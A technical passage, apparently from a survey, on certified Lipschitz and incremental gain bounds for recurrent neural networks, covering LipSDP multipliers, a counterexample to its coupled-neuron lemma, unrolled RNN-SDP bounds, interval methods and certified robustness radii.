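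The two uses also affect training differently. The constrained model must satisfy the inequality throughout training, which guarantees a bound for every network obtained. Revay and colleagues enforced the inequality with a barrier function, and in an experiment with only ten state variables, an epoch took twice as long as for an LSTM. The analysis of fixed weights needs one optimisation after training and doesn't change the training method, but for some networks no P and Λ satisfy the inequality. This analysis can also follow constrained training. The prescribed γ is then feasible from the start, and solving again for P and Λ with the final weights gives the same bound or a smaller one.

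## Which constraints on the activations are valid for pairs of inputs

The matrix inequality uses only the fact that Δwᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ for each neuron. Any further inequality between Δv and Δw could be added with its own multiplier, which could lower the bound but not raise it. An obvious source of such inequalities is that all hidden units normally apply the same function σ. The diagonal multiplier Λ does not use this fact, so it gives the same bound for a network in which every neuron has a different activation with slopes in [0, 1].

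### Coupling neurons that share an activation

In a single run of the network, the points (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) of two neurons lie on the same graph, so the line through them has a slope between 0 and 1:

(wᵢ − wⱼ) ((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Adding such inequalities with non-negative weights produces a multiplier matrix with off-diagonal entries, a kind control theorists have used since the late 1960s. If σ(0) = 0, every doubly hyperdominant matrix is a valid multiplier. These are the matrices whose off-diagonal entries are never positive and whose rows and columns all have non-negative sums. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a theorem of Kulkarni and Safonov that no larger class is valid for all slope-restricted functions through the origin.

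Fazlyab and colleagues carried this coupling over to differences between two runs. The most accurate of their three LipSDP variants assumes that

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ) ((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)) ≥ 0

for every pair of neurons. This is the faulty lemma in LipSDP, and a network with two neurons is enough to refute it.

### A cosine with a Lipschitz bound of zero

Pauli and colleagues, in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, chose the tanh network

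f(u) = −tanh(−u − 1) + tanh(−u + 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, the network differs from the cosine by at most 0.0843. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore close to 1, the steepest slope of the cosine. The constant is about 0.933, and the network reaches this slope near u = ±1.06.

Both input weights are −1, so Δv₁ and Δv₂ are always equal. The coupled inequality then reduces to −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0, which can only be true if Δw₁ = Δw₂. Since the output difference is Δw₂ − Δw₁, the output could never change. With the coupling term as the only multiplier, the LipSDP matrix for a Lipschitz bound L is

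```
[ −L²   0    0 ]
[  0   −1    1 ]
[  0    1   −1 ]
```

This matrix is negative semidefinite for every L, however small, so the faulty method would certify that a good approximation of the cosine is practically constant.

Moving the input from 1 to 2 shows where the reasoning fails. The argument of the first neuron goes from −2 to −3, where tanh is almost flat, so its value falls by only 0.03. The argument of the second goes from 0 to −1, and its value falls by 0.76. The output therefore falls by 0.73. If both biases were zero, the two neurons would always have equal values and the output would be constant, but the biases of −1 and 1 place them on different parts of the curve. In a recurrent network, the hidden state can also do this without any biases.

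Pauli and colleagues also refute the lemma with a counterexample that doesn't involve a network. They take two ReLUs with arguments (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other, and report a value of −2 for the quadratic form, which is twice the left-hand side of the coupled inequality. These arguments actually give −3, because Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1). Arguments of (−1, 0) in the second run would give −2. The form is negative in both cases, so the error doesn't affect the refutation.

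The general reason appears in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020). Written as a function of Δvᵢ, the increment of a neuron is

Δwᵢ = σ(vᵢ + Δvᵢ) − σ(vᵢ),

and this function depends on vᵢ, which generally differs from neuron to neuron. The activations are repeated, but their increments are not. Moving the origin to the first run doesn't help either. The shifted activations do pass through zero, but they are no longer copies of one function.

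### The diagonal test on the same network

With L = 1 and a multiplier of 1 for each of the two neurons, every entry of the LipSDP matrix is −1. Its quadratic form is −(Δu + Δw₁ + Δw₂)², which is never positive, so 1 is a valid bound. The diagonal test can't prove a smaller bound, because its slope constraints allow one neuron to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0, and the output then changes by as much as the input. The product of the norms gives a bound of √2 · √2 = 2.

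| Method | Bound for the cosine network |
|---|---|
| Coupled multipliers (invalid) | arbitrarily close to 0 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 0.933 |
| One multiplier per neuron | 1 |
| Product of norms | 2 |

The remaining 7 per cent comes from ignoring the biases. If we move the biases further apart, to −k and k, the steepest slope approaches 1 as k grows.

The network is also a good test for software. When W is the 2 × 2 zero matrix, U is the column (−1, −1) and C is the row (−1, 1), `gain_bound` should return 1. Any program that returns less than 0.93 uses an invalid constraint or has another error.

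Giving each neuron its own multiplier is already much better than using one multiplier for all of them. Revay and colleagues show this for equilibrium networks, whose hidden vector z solves z = σ(Wz + Ux + b). If W has the rows (0, a) and (0, c), a common multiplier guarantees a unique solution only when a² < 4(1 − c). Separate multipliers guarantee one for any a, as long as c < 1. For the ReLU this condition is also necessary, so a richer multiplier could not weaken it.

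### Why sharing an activation adds nothing

The counterexample rules out one type of coupling. For the ReLU, a short argument rules out every quadratic constraint that relies on repetition. The possible pairs (Δv, Δw) are exactly those with

Δw = S Δv, where S is diagonal and its entries s₁, …, s_q lie between 0 and 1.

Here q is the number of activations. Every actual pair has this form because of the slope restriction. For the converse, take any Δvᵢ and any sᵢ between 0 and 1. If Δvᵢ is positive, a neuron that starts at vᵢ = −(1 − sᵢ) Δvᵢ has output 0 at the start and sᵢ Δvᵢ at the end, so Δwᵢ = sᵢ Δvᵢ. If Δvᵢ is negative, starting at vᵢ = −sᵢ Δvᵢ gives the same result. If Δvᵢ is zero, so is Δwᵢ. Each neuron has its own starting point, so we can choose the slopes independently.

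A constraint on Δv and Δw that holds for a repeated ReLU must therefore hold for every choice of slopes in the box [0, 1]^q. It then also holds for q different activations with slopes in [0, 1], so knowing that the activations are the same yields no additional constraints.

For tanh the set of possible pairs is smaller, because the slope is never near 1 when Δvᵢ is large, but quadratic constraints cannot capture this. For very small differences, Δwᵢ is almost exactly tanh′(vᵢ) Δvᵢ, and the derivative takes every value in (0, 1]. Multiplying both differences by the same factor only rescales a quadratic expression, so a constraint that holds for all small differences must hold for every slope in the box.

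This reasoning assumes that the arguments vᵢ can take any values. In a particular network, the weights, biases and admissible inputs restrict these values. A constraint that used these restrictions could be tighter, but it would hold only for that network or that range of inputs.

### Multipliers checked at the corners

Non-diagonal multipliers are still possible as long as they hold for the whole box of slopes. The general form, a full-block multiplier, is an inequality

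Δvᵀ Q Δv + 2 Δvᵀ N Δw + Δwᵀ R Δw ≥ 0

with symmetric matrices Q and R and an arbitrary matrix N. Substituting Δw = S Δv turns it into the requirement that

Q + N S + S Nᵀ + S R S

be positive semidefinite for every S in the box. The diagonal multiplier is the case Q = 0, N = Λ and R = −2Λ, for which the expression becomes 2Λ S (I − S).

The box contains infinitely many matrices S, but checking its 2^q corners, where every slope is 0 or 1, is enough if no diagonal entry of R is positive. For a fixed Δv, the expression is quadratic in the slopes, and the coefficient of sᵢ² is Rᵢᵢ Δvᵢ². The condition on R therefore makes the expression concave in each slope separately, so it takes its smallest value at a corner. In the plain network, this condition adds no restriction, because the matrix inequality already requires P + R to be negative semidefinite and P is positive semidefinite.

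A small example shows what the extra freedom can achieve. Let W = 0, let U have the rows (1, 0) and (−1/2, √3/2), and let y be the sum of two ReLUs. Depending on which ReLUs are active, the gradient of the output is zero, one of the two rows or their sum. The rows have length 1 and form an angle of 120 degrees, so their sum also has length 1, and the true gain is 1. The best diagonal multiplier is Λ = 1.5 I, and it gives √1.125, or about 1.06. The full-block inequality

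(4/3) (Δv₁² + Δv₁ Δv₂ + Δv₂²) − (Δw₁ + Δw₂)² ≥ 0

closes the gap. At the corner where both slopes are 1, the left-hand side equals (Δv₁ − Δv₂)²/3. Where only the first slope is 1, it equals (Δv₁ + 2Δv₂)²/3, and where only the second is 1, (2Δv₁ + Δv₂)²/3. With both slopes 0, only the first term remains, which is never negative. The inequality is therefore valid, and in this network its first term is |Δu|² and its second |Δy|², so it directly states that the gain is at most 1. It links the two neurons, but it doesn't require them to have the same activation.

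The diagonal bound cannot be improved for some networks, such as those with one hidden layer, a single input and a single output. If we multiply each neuron's input weight by its output weight, the diagonal bound is the sum of the positive products or the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, whichever is larger. Some choice of slopes in the box always reaches this value, so no other quadratic constraint on the increments can give a smaller bound.

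The number of corners limits the method to small networks. Ten activations require 1,024 additional matrix inequalities, twenty require more than a million, and a hundred require about 10³⁰. One compromise is to divide the neurons into small groups and allow coupling only within each group. A hundred neurons in groups of five require 20 · 32 = 640 additional inequalities, each for a 5 × 5 matrix. The resulting bound is valid and never worse than the diagonal bound, but how much it improves depends on whether neurons whose slopes interact are in the same group.

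*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives a complete set of incremental constraints for the ReLU and presents it as potentially less conservative than LipSDP. Any of these constraints that involve only Δv and Δw must be full-block multipliers in the sense above. Any improvement from them comes from treating the slopes of several neurons jointly, as in the 120-degree example.

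A few corners can also show that no multiplier will succeed. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies a continuous-time network whose weight matrix has the rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). A storage function ΔxᵀPΔx proves contraction only if the same P works for every choice of slopes. The corner with slopes 1 and 0 requires P₂₂ > 4P₁₁, and the corner with slopes 0 and 1 requires P₁₁ > 4P₂₂. Since P₁₁ and P₂₂ must be positive, these conditions contradict each other. The obstacle here is the fixed quadratic storage function, so adding more constraints on the activations would not help.

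### Constraints that only the ReLU satisfies

The ReLU has properties that most slope-restricted functions lack. For w = max(0, v),

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, and w (v − w) = 0.

The first two properties hold for every neuron, so their products across neurons are also non-negative, for example wᵢ wⱼ ≥ 0 and wᵢ (wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0. The third property is an equation, so its multiplier may have either sign. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2020), in *l₂ Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals*, had used the fact that ReLU outputs are non-negative to prove stability of recurrent networks. They used copositive matrices, whose quadratic forms need only be non-negative for vectors without negative entries. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so they replaced the condition with a stricter one that a semidefinite program can check.

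None of the three properties carries over to differences. If the argument of a ReLU rises from −1 to 1, then Δv = 2 and Δw = 1, so Δw is less than Δv and Δw (Δv − Δw) is 1 instead of 0. If the argument falls from 1 to −1, Δw is negative.

The complete set of constraints on a single run, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived alongside the incremental set, is as tight as quadratic constraints can be, because only the repeated ReLU and its mirror image satisfy all of them. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the complete set involves 2^N copositivity conditions for N activations. That paper certifies only that the state of an undisturbed system returns to zero, and does not cover pairs of inputs. The 2024 paper on stability and performance and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for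 Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both bound the ordinary gain from the zero state, and their network equations contain no biases.

The improvement is large in this setting. For a network with two ReLUs, the 2026 paper gives the following upper bounds on the ordinary gain. The columns show how many past time steps the constraints link to the present one.

| Constraints | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
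|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes in [0, 1], shared activation | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU-specific | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

The bound of 1.136 in this table is not a robustness certificate, because the network's incremental gain is larger. Each of the network's two inputs acts directly on one ReLU, so we can choose inputs that keep both arguments positive. Both ReLUs then leave their arguments unchanged, and small differences between two runs obey a linear system. The frequency response of this system peaks at about 1.70, for disturbances that oscillate at roughly 0.37 radians per time step. This is about 50 per cent above the certified bound on the ordinary gain. That bound is still correct, because the ordinary gain compares each run only with the zero run, in which the arguments of both ReLUs are exactly at the kink.

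Diagonal multipliers are a special case of those in the first column of the table, so for pairs of inputs the diagonal test can't give a bound below 14.22 for this network, and it may not give a finite bound at all. The true incremental gain lies between 1.70 and the certified bound of 14.22, which is more than eight times as large.

In another example, the ordinary gain is finite but the incremental gain is infinite. Vahedi Noori and colleagues analyse a feedback loop with a single ReLU and an adjustable strength α. With the ReLU-specific constraints over twelve time steps, they prove stability up to α ≈ 181, and the same inequality implies a finite ordinary gain. They simulated the system at α = 100 from 20 random initial states, and it returned to zero every time. But when the input keeps the argument of the ReLU positive, the loop is linear and becomes unstable once α exceeds about 1.087.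 At α = 100, a difference between two such runs grows by a factor of about 199 per time step. We can keep both runs in this regime for as long as we like by making the initial difference small enough, so the incremental gain is infinite.

### Dynamic multipliers

Dynamic multipliers link the values of an activation at different times. The best-known ones are the Zames–Falb multipliers, which *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) calls O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers to recognise O'Shea's part in their development. The definition in *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) uses a filter with non-negative coefficients that sum to at most 1 and a coefficient of zero for the present time step. With a single coefficient h for the previous step and σ(0) = 0, the resulting inequality for one run is

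Σₜ (w(t) − h w(t−1)) (v(t) − w(t)) ≥ 0.

This constraint relies on the same fact as the coupling of neurons, that (v(t), w(t)) and (v(t−1), w(t−1)) are two points on the same graph. It fails for differences in the same way. Suppose the argument of a ReLU is 1 and then 0 in the first run, and 0 and then −1 in the second. Then Δv is 1 at both steps, while Δw is 1 and then 0. When these differences replace v and w, the first term of the sum is 0 and the second is −h.

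The proof about the box of slopes also applies to dynamic constraints if we count each neuron at each time step as a separate activation. A dynamic constraint on differences is therefore valid only if it holds for slopes that change arbitrarily from one step to the next. In the two-ReLU example, linking just one past step lowered the slope-based bound on the ordinary gain from 14.22 to 1.787, but this reduction is not available for pairs of inputs.

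A theorem's assumptions often show which kind of constraint it uses. For example, *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) includes the condition φ(0) = 0, where φ is the activation, in its definition of slope restriction. The incremental inequality for a single neuron does not need this condition, because φ(0) cancels when we subtract two runs. If a theorem requires φ(0) = 0, its multipliers probably constrain a run relative to zero, and the reader should check the definition of the gain before using the bound for robustness.

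Diagonal multipliers that change over time are valid for pairs, because each inequality still concerns one neuron at one time step. But for a bound that covers all sequence lengths, periodic multipliers do no better than constant ones. Suppose P(t) and Λ(t) repeat every N steps and satisfy the matrix inequality at every step, with P(t+1) in place of P in the middle block. The inequality is affine in the unknowns, so averaging it over one period gives a constant solution with the same γ.

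## Bounds for sequences of a fixed length

Many networks only process sequences of a known length N, such as a hundred sensor readings. The matrices P and Λ can then change from step to step without repeating, because the bound only has to hold up to step N. The usual way to use this freedom is to unroll the network into N layers and solve a LipSDP-type program, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer do in their RNN-SDP method.

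### The unrolled program

RNN-SDP collects all inputs and hidden states of the N steps in one long vector,

z = (u(0), …, u(N−1), x(0), …, x(N)),

which has mN + n(N+1) entries. The initial state x(0) counts as part of the input, and the output is only the last value, C x(N). The program looks for the smallest ρ for which

|C Δx(N)|² − ρ (|Δx(0)|² + Σ |Δu(t)|²) + 2 Σ Δx(t+1)ᵀ Λ(t) (W Δx(t) + U Δu(t) − Δx(t+1)) ≤ 0

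holds for every vector Δz, with both sums running from t = 0 to N − 1. Each Λ(t) is diagonal and non-negative, so every neuron has its own multiplier at every step. For two actual runs the terms with Λ(t) are non-negative, and √ρ therefore bounds the change in the last output per unit of joint error in the inputs and the initial state. The program needs no storage function because all the intermediate states remain in the matrix.

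The following function sets up this program for slopes in [0, 1], with the same imports as `gain_bound`:

```python
def last_output_bound(W, U, C, N):
    n, m = U.shape
    I = np.eye(m * N + n * (N + 1))
    u = lambda t: I[m*t : m*(t+1)]                # selects u(t)
    x = lambda t: I[m*N + n*t : m*N + n*(t+1)]    # selects x(t)
    E = I[: m*N + n]                              # all inputs and x(0)
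    rho = cp.Variable()
    Y = C @ x(N)
    M = Y.T @ Y - rho * (E.T @ E)
    for t in range(N):
        L = cp.diag(cp.Variable(n))               # multipliers of step t
        S = x(t+1).T @ L @ (W @ x(t) + U @ u(t) - x(t+1))
        M = M + S + S.T
    cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(rho), [M << 0]).solve()
    return float(np.sqrt(rho.value))
```

The result applies to the output after exactly N steps. An earlier output may be more sensitive to input changes, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve the semidefinite program once for each length from 1 to N and take the largest value.

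They chose the last output because they believe that the gain of the whole output sequence can understate the sensitivity of single steps. But a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, and it is never smaller for the whole sequence than for any single output. In their example, the input differences at two steps are 4 and 3 and the output differences are 5 and 0, so the ratio is 5/5 = 1 for the whole sequence and 5/4 for the first step alone. The first output doesn't depend on the second input, so we can make the second inputs equal, which raises the ratio for the whole sequence to at least 5/4.

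Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the last output alone still makes sense when only the final prediction matters. If the whole output sequence matters, one semidefinite program for the longest length is enough, because the Lipschitz constant from the input sequence to the whole output sequence never decreases with length.

### Comparison with the stationary bound

To compare the two methods, we need to apply both to the same quantity. Let the output be the whole sequence C x(0), …, C x(N), so that the sum of all |C Δx(t)|² replaces the first term of the unrolled inequality. Now suppose that P, Λ and γ² satisfy the stationary matrix inequality. It holds for arbitrary vectors, so we can apply it to the components Δx(t), Δu(t) and Δx(t+1) of any Δz. Adding the N inequalities cancels the intermediate storage terms and leaves

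Σ |C Δx(t)|² + Δx(N)ᵀ P Δx(N) − γ² Σ |Δu(t)|² + 2 Σ Δx(t+1)ᵀ Λ (W Δx(t) + U Δu(t) − Δx(t+1)) ≤ Δx(0)ᵀ P Δx(0),

again with sums from 0 to N − 1. Since P ⪰ CᵀC, the second term is at least |C Δx(N)|² and covers the last output. If both runs start from the same state, the right-hand side is zero, and the unrolled inequality holds with Λ(t) = Λ and ρ = γ². If the initial state counts as an input, the same conclusion follows once γ²I − P is positive semidefinite. Every stationary solution is therefore feasible for the unrolled program, and the unrolled bound is never worse. The argument also works for the last output alone, provided that the stationary program bounds the energy-to-peak gain instead.

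The unrolled program can improve on the stationary bound only by varying the unknowns over time. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers of a feedforward network as the time steps of a time-varying system and apply dynamic programming. For an unrolled network, this turns the large inequality into N inequalities of the stationary size, linked by storage matrices P(0), …, P(N). Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, prove that such a layer-by-layer decomposition is exact for given multipliers. If the matrices P(t) stay bounded as N grows, averaging them over time shows that the unrolled bound converges to the stationary one, so the improvement is confined to fairly short sequences.

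The drawback is the size of the matrix. With 32 hidden units, 3 inputs and N = 100 steps, it has 3 · 100 + 32 · 101 = 3,532 rows, against 67 for the stationary inequality. At N = 1 both matrices have 67 rows. The number of unknowns grows much less, from 561 to 3,201, because the unrolled program has no matrix P. Most entries of the large matrix are zero, since each step is coupled only to adjacent steps, but a solver that does not exploit this needs roughly 150,000 times as many operations to factorise it once as it needs for the smaller matrix.

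The unrolled program always has a solution, even for an unstable network. Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that their method must be combined with training that guarantees stability, but this is necessary only if the bound is to stay finite for all lengths. A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. For a neuron with a recurrent weight of 1.2, an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 1, the bound is about 7.7 after ten steps and about 100 million after a hundred.

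### Why the bound can fall with length

The tanh neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 1 has a stationary bound of 2.5. Its unrolled program can also be solved by hand. If the multiplier of each step equals the next storage coefficient p(t+1), the inequality for that step reduces to

1/p(t+1) ≥ a²/p(t) + b²/ρ.

The initial state counts as an input, so p(0) = ρ, and the output requires p(N) = c². Solving the recursion with equality gives

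√ρ = |c| √(a²ᴺ + b² (1 + a² + … + a²ᴺ⁻²)).

Without a bias, the neuron reaches this value in the limit of small inputs around zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so the bound is exact. The initial state affects the last output with a weight of 0.8ᴺ. The latest input has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.4, and so on. The bound is √(0.64 + 0.25) ≈ 0.943 after one step and falls towards 0.5/√(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.833 as N grows. The table compares the bound with two other quantities for the same neuron, which the unrolled program also gives exactly.

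| Length N | Last output, initial state as input | Last output, initial state fixed | Whole output, initial state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.640 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.829 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.48 |
| limit | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.50 |

As N grows, only the quantity that RNN-SDP bounds becomes smaller. A disturbance of the initial state has a large effect after one step and almost none after ten, and each of the many inputs that replace it has a weaker effect. If the initial state is fixed, the bound on the last output rises with N. The values in the last column rise much further because they include the effects on all outputs, and at N = 100 the value is within one per cent of the stationary bound.

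The bound can rise even when the neuron is stable. With an input weight of 1 instead of 0.5, the neuron is just as stable, but the value in the first column rises from 1.28 to 1.67. In general, the value falls if b² is less than 1 − a² and rises if b² is greater.

### Errors in the initial state

Hamelbeck and Schiffer include the initial state because some applications restart the network repeatedly. In model predictive control, for example, a controller estimates the current state at every step, predicts a limited number of steps ahead and uses the prediction to choose its action. An error in the estimate then enters every prediction and never has time to fade. Hamelbeck and Schiffer argue that stationary methods such as that of Revay and colleagues leave this effect out.

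The objection applies only to γ considered alone, because the storage function bounds the initial-state term d(a, b). But that one term covers all outputs together, so it doesn't show how much of an initial error remains at a particular step. The unrolled program can be set up for exactly that step.

A weakness of RNN-SDP here is that it adds the squared error of the initial state to the squared errors of the inputs, even though the two may have unrelated units, as with a hidden state and a water inflow. The remedy is the same as for inputs with different accuracies. If the initial state of the neuron is known ten times as accurately as the inputs, its weight should be 0.08 instead of 0.8 at N = 1. The bound is then about 0.51 after one step and rises towards 0.833, so the choice of units determines whether short or long sequences appear more sensitive.

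### The experiment with three tanks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. The inputs are the inflows, and each tank drains into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. A simulation supplied 1,000 sequences of 100 one-second steps, 70 per cent of them for training. The training loss skipped the first 25 steps of each sequence, which depend heavily on the initial state, and included a penalty that rises steeply once ‖W‖ exceeds 1. Training ended only when ‖W‖ was below 1, so all 100 tanh networks in the test were contracting.

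For each sequence length from 1 to 100, Hamelbeck and Schiffer compared the certified bound with the largest amplification they could find. They searched first by sampling ten million random pairs of inputs, and then by using gradient ascent from five random starting points to adjust both the input sequence and its disturbance. Gradient ascent always found larger amplifications, and the gap grew with length, so random sampling alone would have made the networks look more robust than they are.

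Averaged over the 100 networks, the certified bound was less than 1 per cent above the result of the gradient-based search at length 1. The gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30 per cent. Both curves fell at first and were nearly flat after about ten steps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute this shape to the stability enforced in training, but the single neuron shows that stability explains only why the curves level off. Their initial fall also depends on the size of the input weights relative to the memory of the network. The worst disturbances of long sequences are consistent with this account. In the example that Hamelbeck and Schiffer plot, the two input sequences are practically identical until shortly before the end, because the effect of any earlier difference would have faded by the last step.

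On average, the bound is loose by at most the 30 per cent gap, and part of that gap may come from the search. For 100 steps and three inputs, gradient ascent has to adjust 600 numbers, 300 for the input sequence and 300 for the disturbance, and the five starting points may all lead to local maxima. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think it more likely that the bound itself becomes looser, but they report no test that separates the two causes.

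The experiment also leaves open how much the semidefinite program contributes. Since ‖W‖ is below 1, multiplying norms already gives a bound that stays finite for every length,

‖C‖ √(‖W‖²ᴺ + ‖U‖² (1 + ‖W‖² + … + ‖W‖²ᴺ⁻²)),

which is exact for the single neuron. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compare RNN-SDP neither with this formula nor with a stationary bound, and they report neither the number of hidden units nor the computing times. Their results show that the unrolled bound is fairly tight on small-norm networks for one simulated system. Whether it is worth its cost compared with the cheaper bounds is a question the experiment doesn't address.

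### Slope bounds from known input ranges

The bounds so far allow any input, but engineers often scale inputs to a fixed range such as [−1, 1]. The arguments of the activations are then limited too, and each neuron may have a narrower slope interval than [0, 1]. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute these intervals step by step:

1. Start with a range for every input and every component of the initial state. For tanh, [−1, 1] is a safe choice for the state.
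2. Find the smallest and largest argument vᵢ of each neuron. Since vᵢ is a weighted sum, this only requires choosing the upper or lower end of each range according to the sign of its weight.
3. Determine the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that interval. For tanh, the smallest slope is at the end farther from zero. The largest is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise it is the slope at the nearer end.
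4. Apply tanh to both ends of the interval. This gives the range of the state for the next step.

The slope intervals then enter the unrolled program separately for each neuron and step. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) show in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* that these intervals are valid for pairs of inputs, because if two inputs to a neuron lie in the assumed range, so do all the points between them, and the slopes at those points determine the difference quotient. Both runs, including the disturbed one, must therefore stay within the assumed range. If a ReLU is active throughout its input range, both slope limits are 1 and the neuron becomes linear.

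Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope intervals never make a LipSDP bound worse. However, their printed formula for the largest slope of tanh always uses the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero, which is wrong when the interval contains zero. For arguments between −1 and 2, it gives 0.42 instead of 1. A program that uses this formula may compute a value below the true Lipschitz constant.

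In the tank experiment, restricting the inputs to [−1, 1] lowered the bound by only 1.1 per cent on average. The reduction was 0.8 per cent for lengths up to 10 and slightly more for longer sequences. Hamelbeck and Schiffer concluded that this improvement doesn't justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs. They explain that the most sensitive inputs already lie in this range, close to the steepest part of tanh. In the single-neuron example with inputs in [−1, 1], the range of the neuron's argument shrinks from ±1.3 at the first step to about ±1.16, which raises the smallest slope from 0.26 to 0.33. The largest slope remains 1, and because the worst case uses that slope at every step, the bound doesn't change.

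The result would be different for inputs that stay away from zero. If the inputs of the same neuron lie between 1 and 2, its argument is positive from the second step on, and its largest slope falls to about 0.33 after several more steps. For long sequences, the bound on the last output is then about 0.17 instead of 0.833. Restricting the inputs to a small region can also lower the bound. For a feedforward network that recognises handwritten digits, Hashemi and colleagues obtained a Lipschitz bound of 6.75 in the neighbourhood of one image, against 14.38 for all inputs. In their tests with random tanh networks, this advantage disappeared as the region grew. The 1.1 per cent from the tanks is therefore weak evidence about a network that works near a fixed operating point far from zero.

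If the initial range of a tanh state is [−1, 1] and the input range is constant, the state's range can only shrink from one step to the next. The local slope intervals of the first step are therefore valid at every step, so we can use them in the stationary inequality without unrolling the network. Unrolling adds only the narrower intervals of the later steps.

### Enclosing the gradient in intervals

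*Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Guo, Li and Farjudian, 2023) handles fixed lengths without semidefinite programming and uses the exact shape of the activation. It computes intervals that are certain to contain the network's gradient. Where a network has kinks, it uses Clarke's generalised gradient, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits. For the ReLU at zero, this is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant of a single output over a box of inputs is the largest norm of this generalised gradient in the box.

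Intervals for a large box are wide, so the first bound is usually poor. The algorithm improves it by bisecting the boxes into smaller ones on which the gradient varies less. This yields a certified estimate and, unlike a semidefinite bound, also locates the region of the input domain where the network is least robust. Guo and colleagues tested the method on plain recurrent networks.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) presents the earlier, feedforward version. It proves that its algorithm can approximate the true Lipschitz constant as closely as desired for differentiable networks, and also for ReLU networks whose weights avoid certain special arrangements. The software rounds the ends of every interval outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result, whereas the output of an ordinary semidefinite solver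 needs a separate check.

Zhou and colleagues classify their method as validated but not scalable. A sequence of 100 steps with three inputs has 300 dimensions, and halving the range in every dimension once would produce 2³⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10⁹⁰. Bisection can skip many of them, but the method still cannot handle long sequences unless most of the inputs have little effect. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also consider the recurrent version strongest on short sequences with few dimensions, and they object that it assumes a fixed initial state. This restriction seems easier to remove than the limit on size, since the gradient with respect to the initial state can be enclosed in the same way, which adds one dimension for each hidden unit.

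## From a gain bound to a robustness certificate for a classifier or predictor

A disturbance changes a classifier's prediction only if it moves the scores enough for another class to overtake the highest-scoring one. A gain bound limits how far a disturbance of a given size can move the scores. Comparing this limit with the gap between the top two scores gives a disturbance size below which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

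### Margin and certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. Let z be the vector of logits for some input sequence and j the winning class. The margin g is the lead over the runner-up, z_j minus the largest other logit. Suppose that a disturbance Δu of the input sequence changes the logits by at most |Δz| ≤ L ‖Δu‖. The lead over another class i then changes by

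|Δz_j − Δz_i| ≤ √2 |Δz| ≤ √2 L ‖Δu‖.

The factor √2 is the length of the vector with entries 1 and −1, and the change reaches it when the winner loses exactly as much as its rival gains. The class therefore stays the same as long as

‖Δu‖ < r = g / (√2 L).

Here r is the certified radius of this input sequence. With a margin of 2.8 and L = 2.5, r is about 0.79. For a two-class network that compares a single score with a threshold, the radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by L, without the factor √2.

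We can also bound each lead directly by replacing the matrix C in the semidefinite program with the row c_j − c_i. This gives a bound L_ij on the change in the lead of j over i, and the radius is the smallest value of (z_j − z_i)/L_ij over all rivals i. This radius is never smaller than the one obtained from C, because doubling P, Λ and γ² turns any solution for C into one for the single row. This method requires solving one program per pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes.

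The margin should be computed from the logits, not from the softmax probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so a difference in probability also gives a valid radius, √2 (p_j − p_i)/L. But this radius is never larger than the one from the logits, and it cannot exceed √2/L, however large the logit margin is.

L alone is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying the output weights and biases by ten makes L and every margin ten times as large but leaves the predictions and the radii unchanged.

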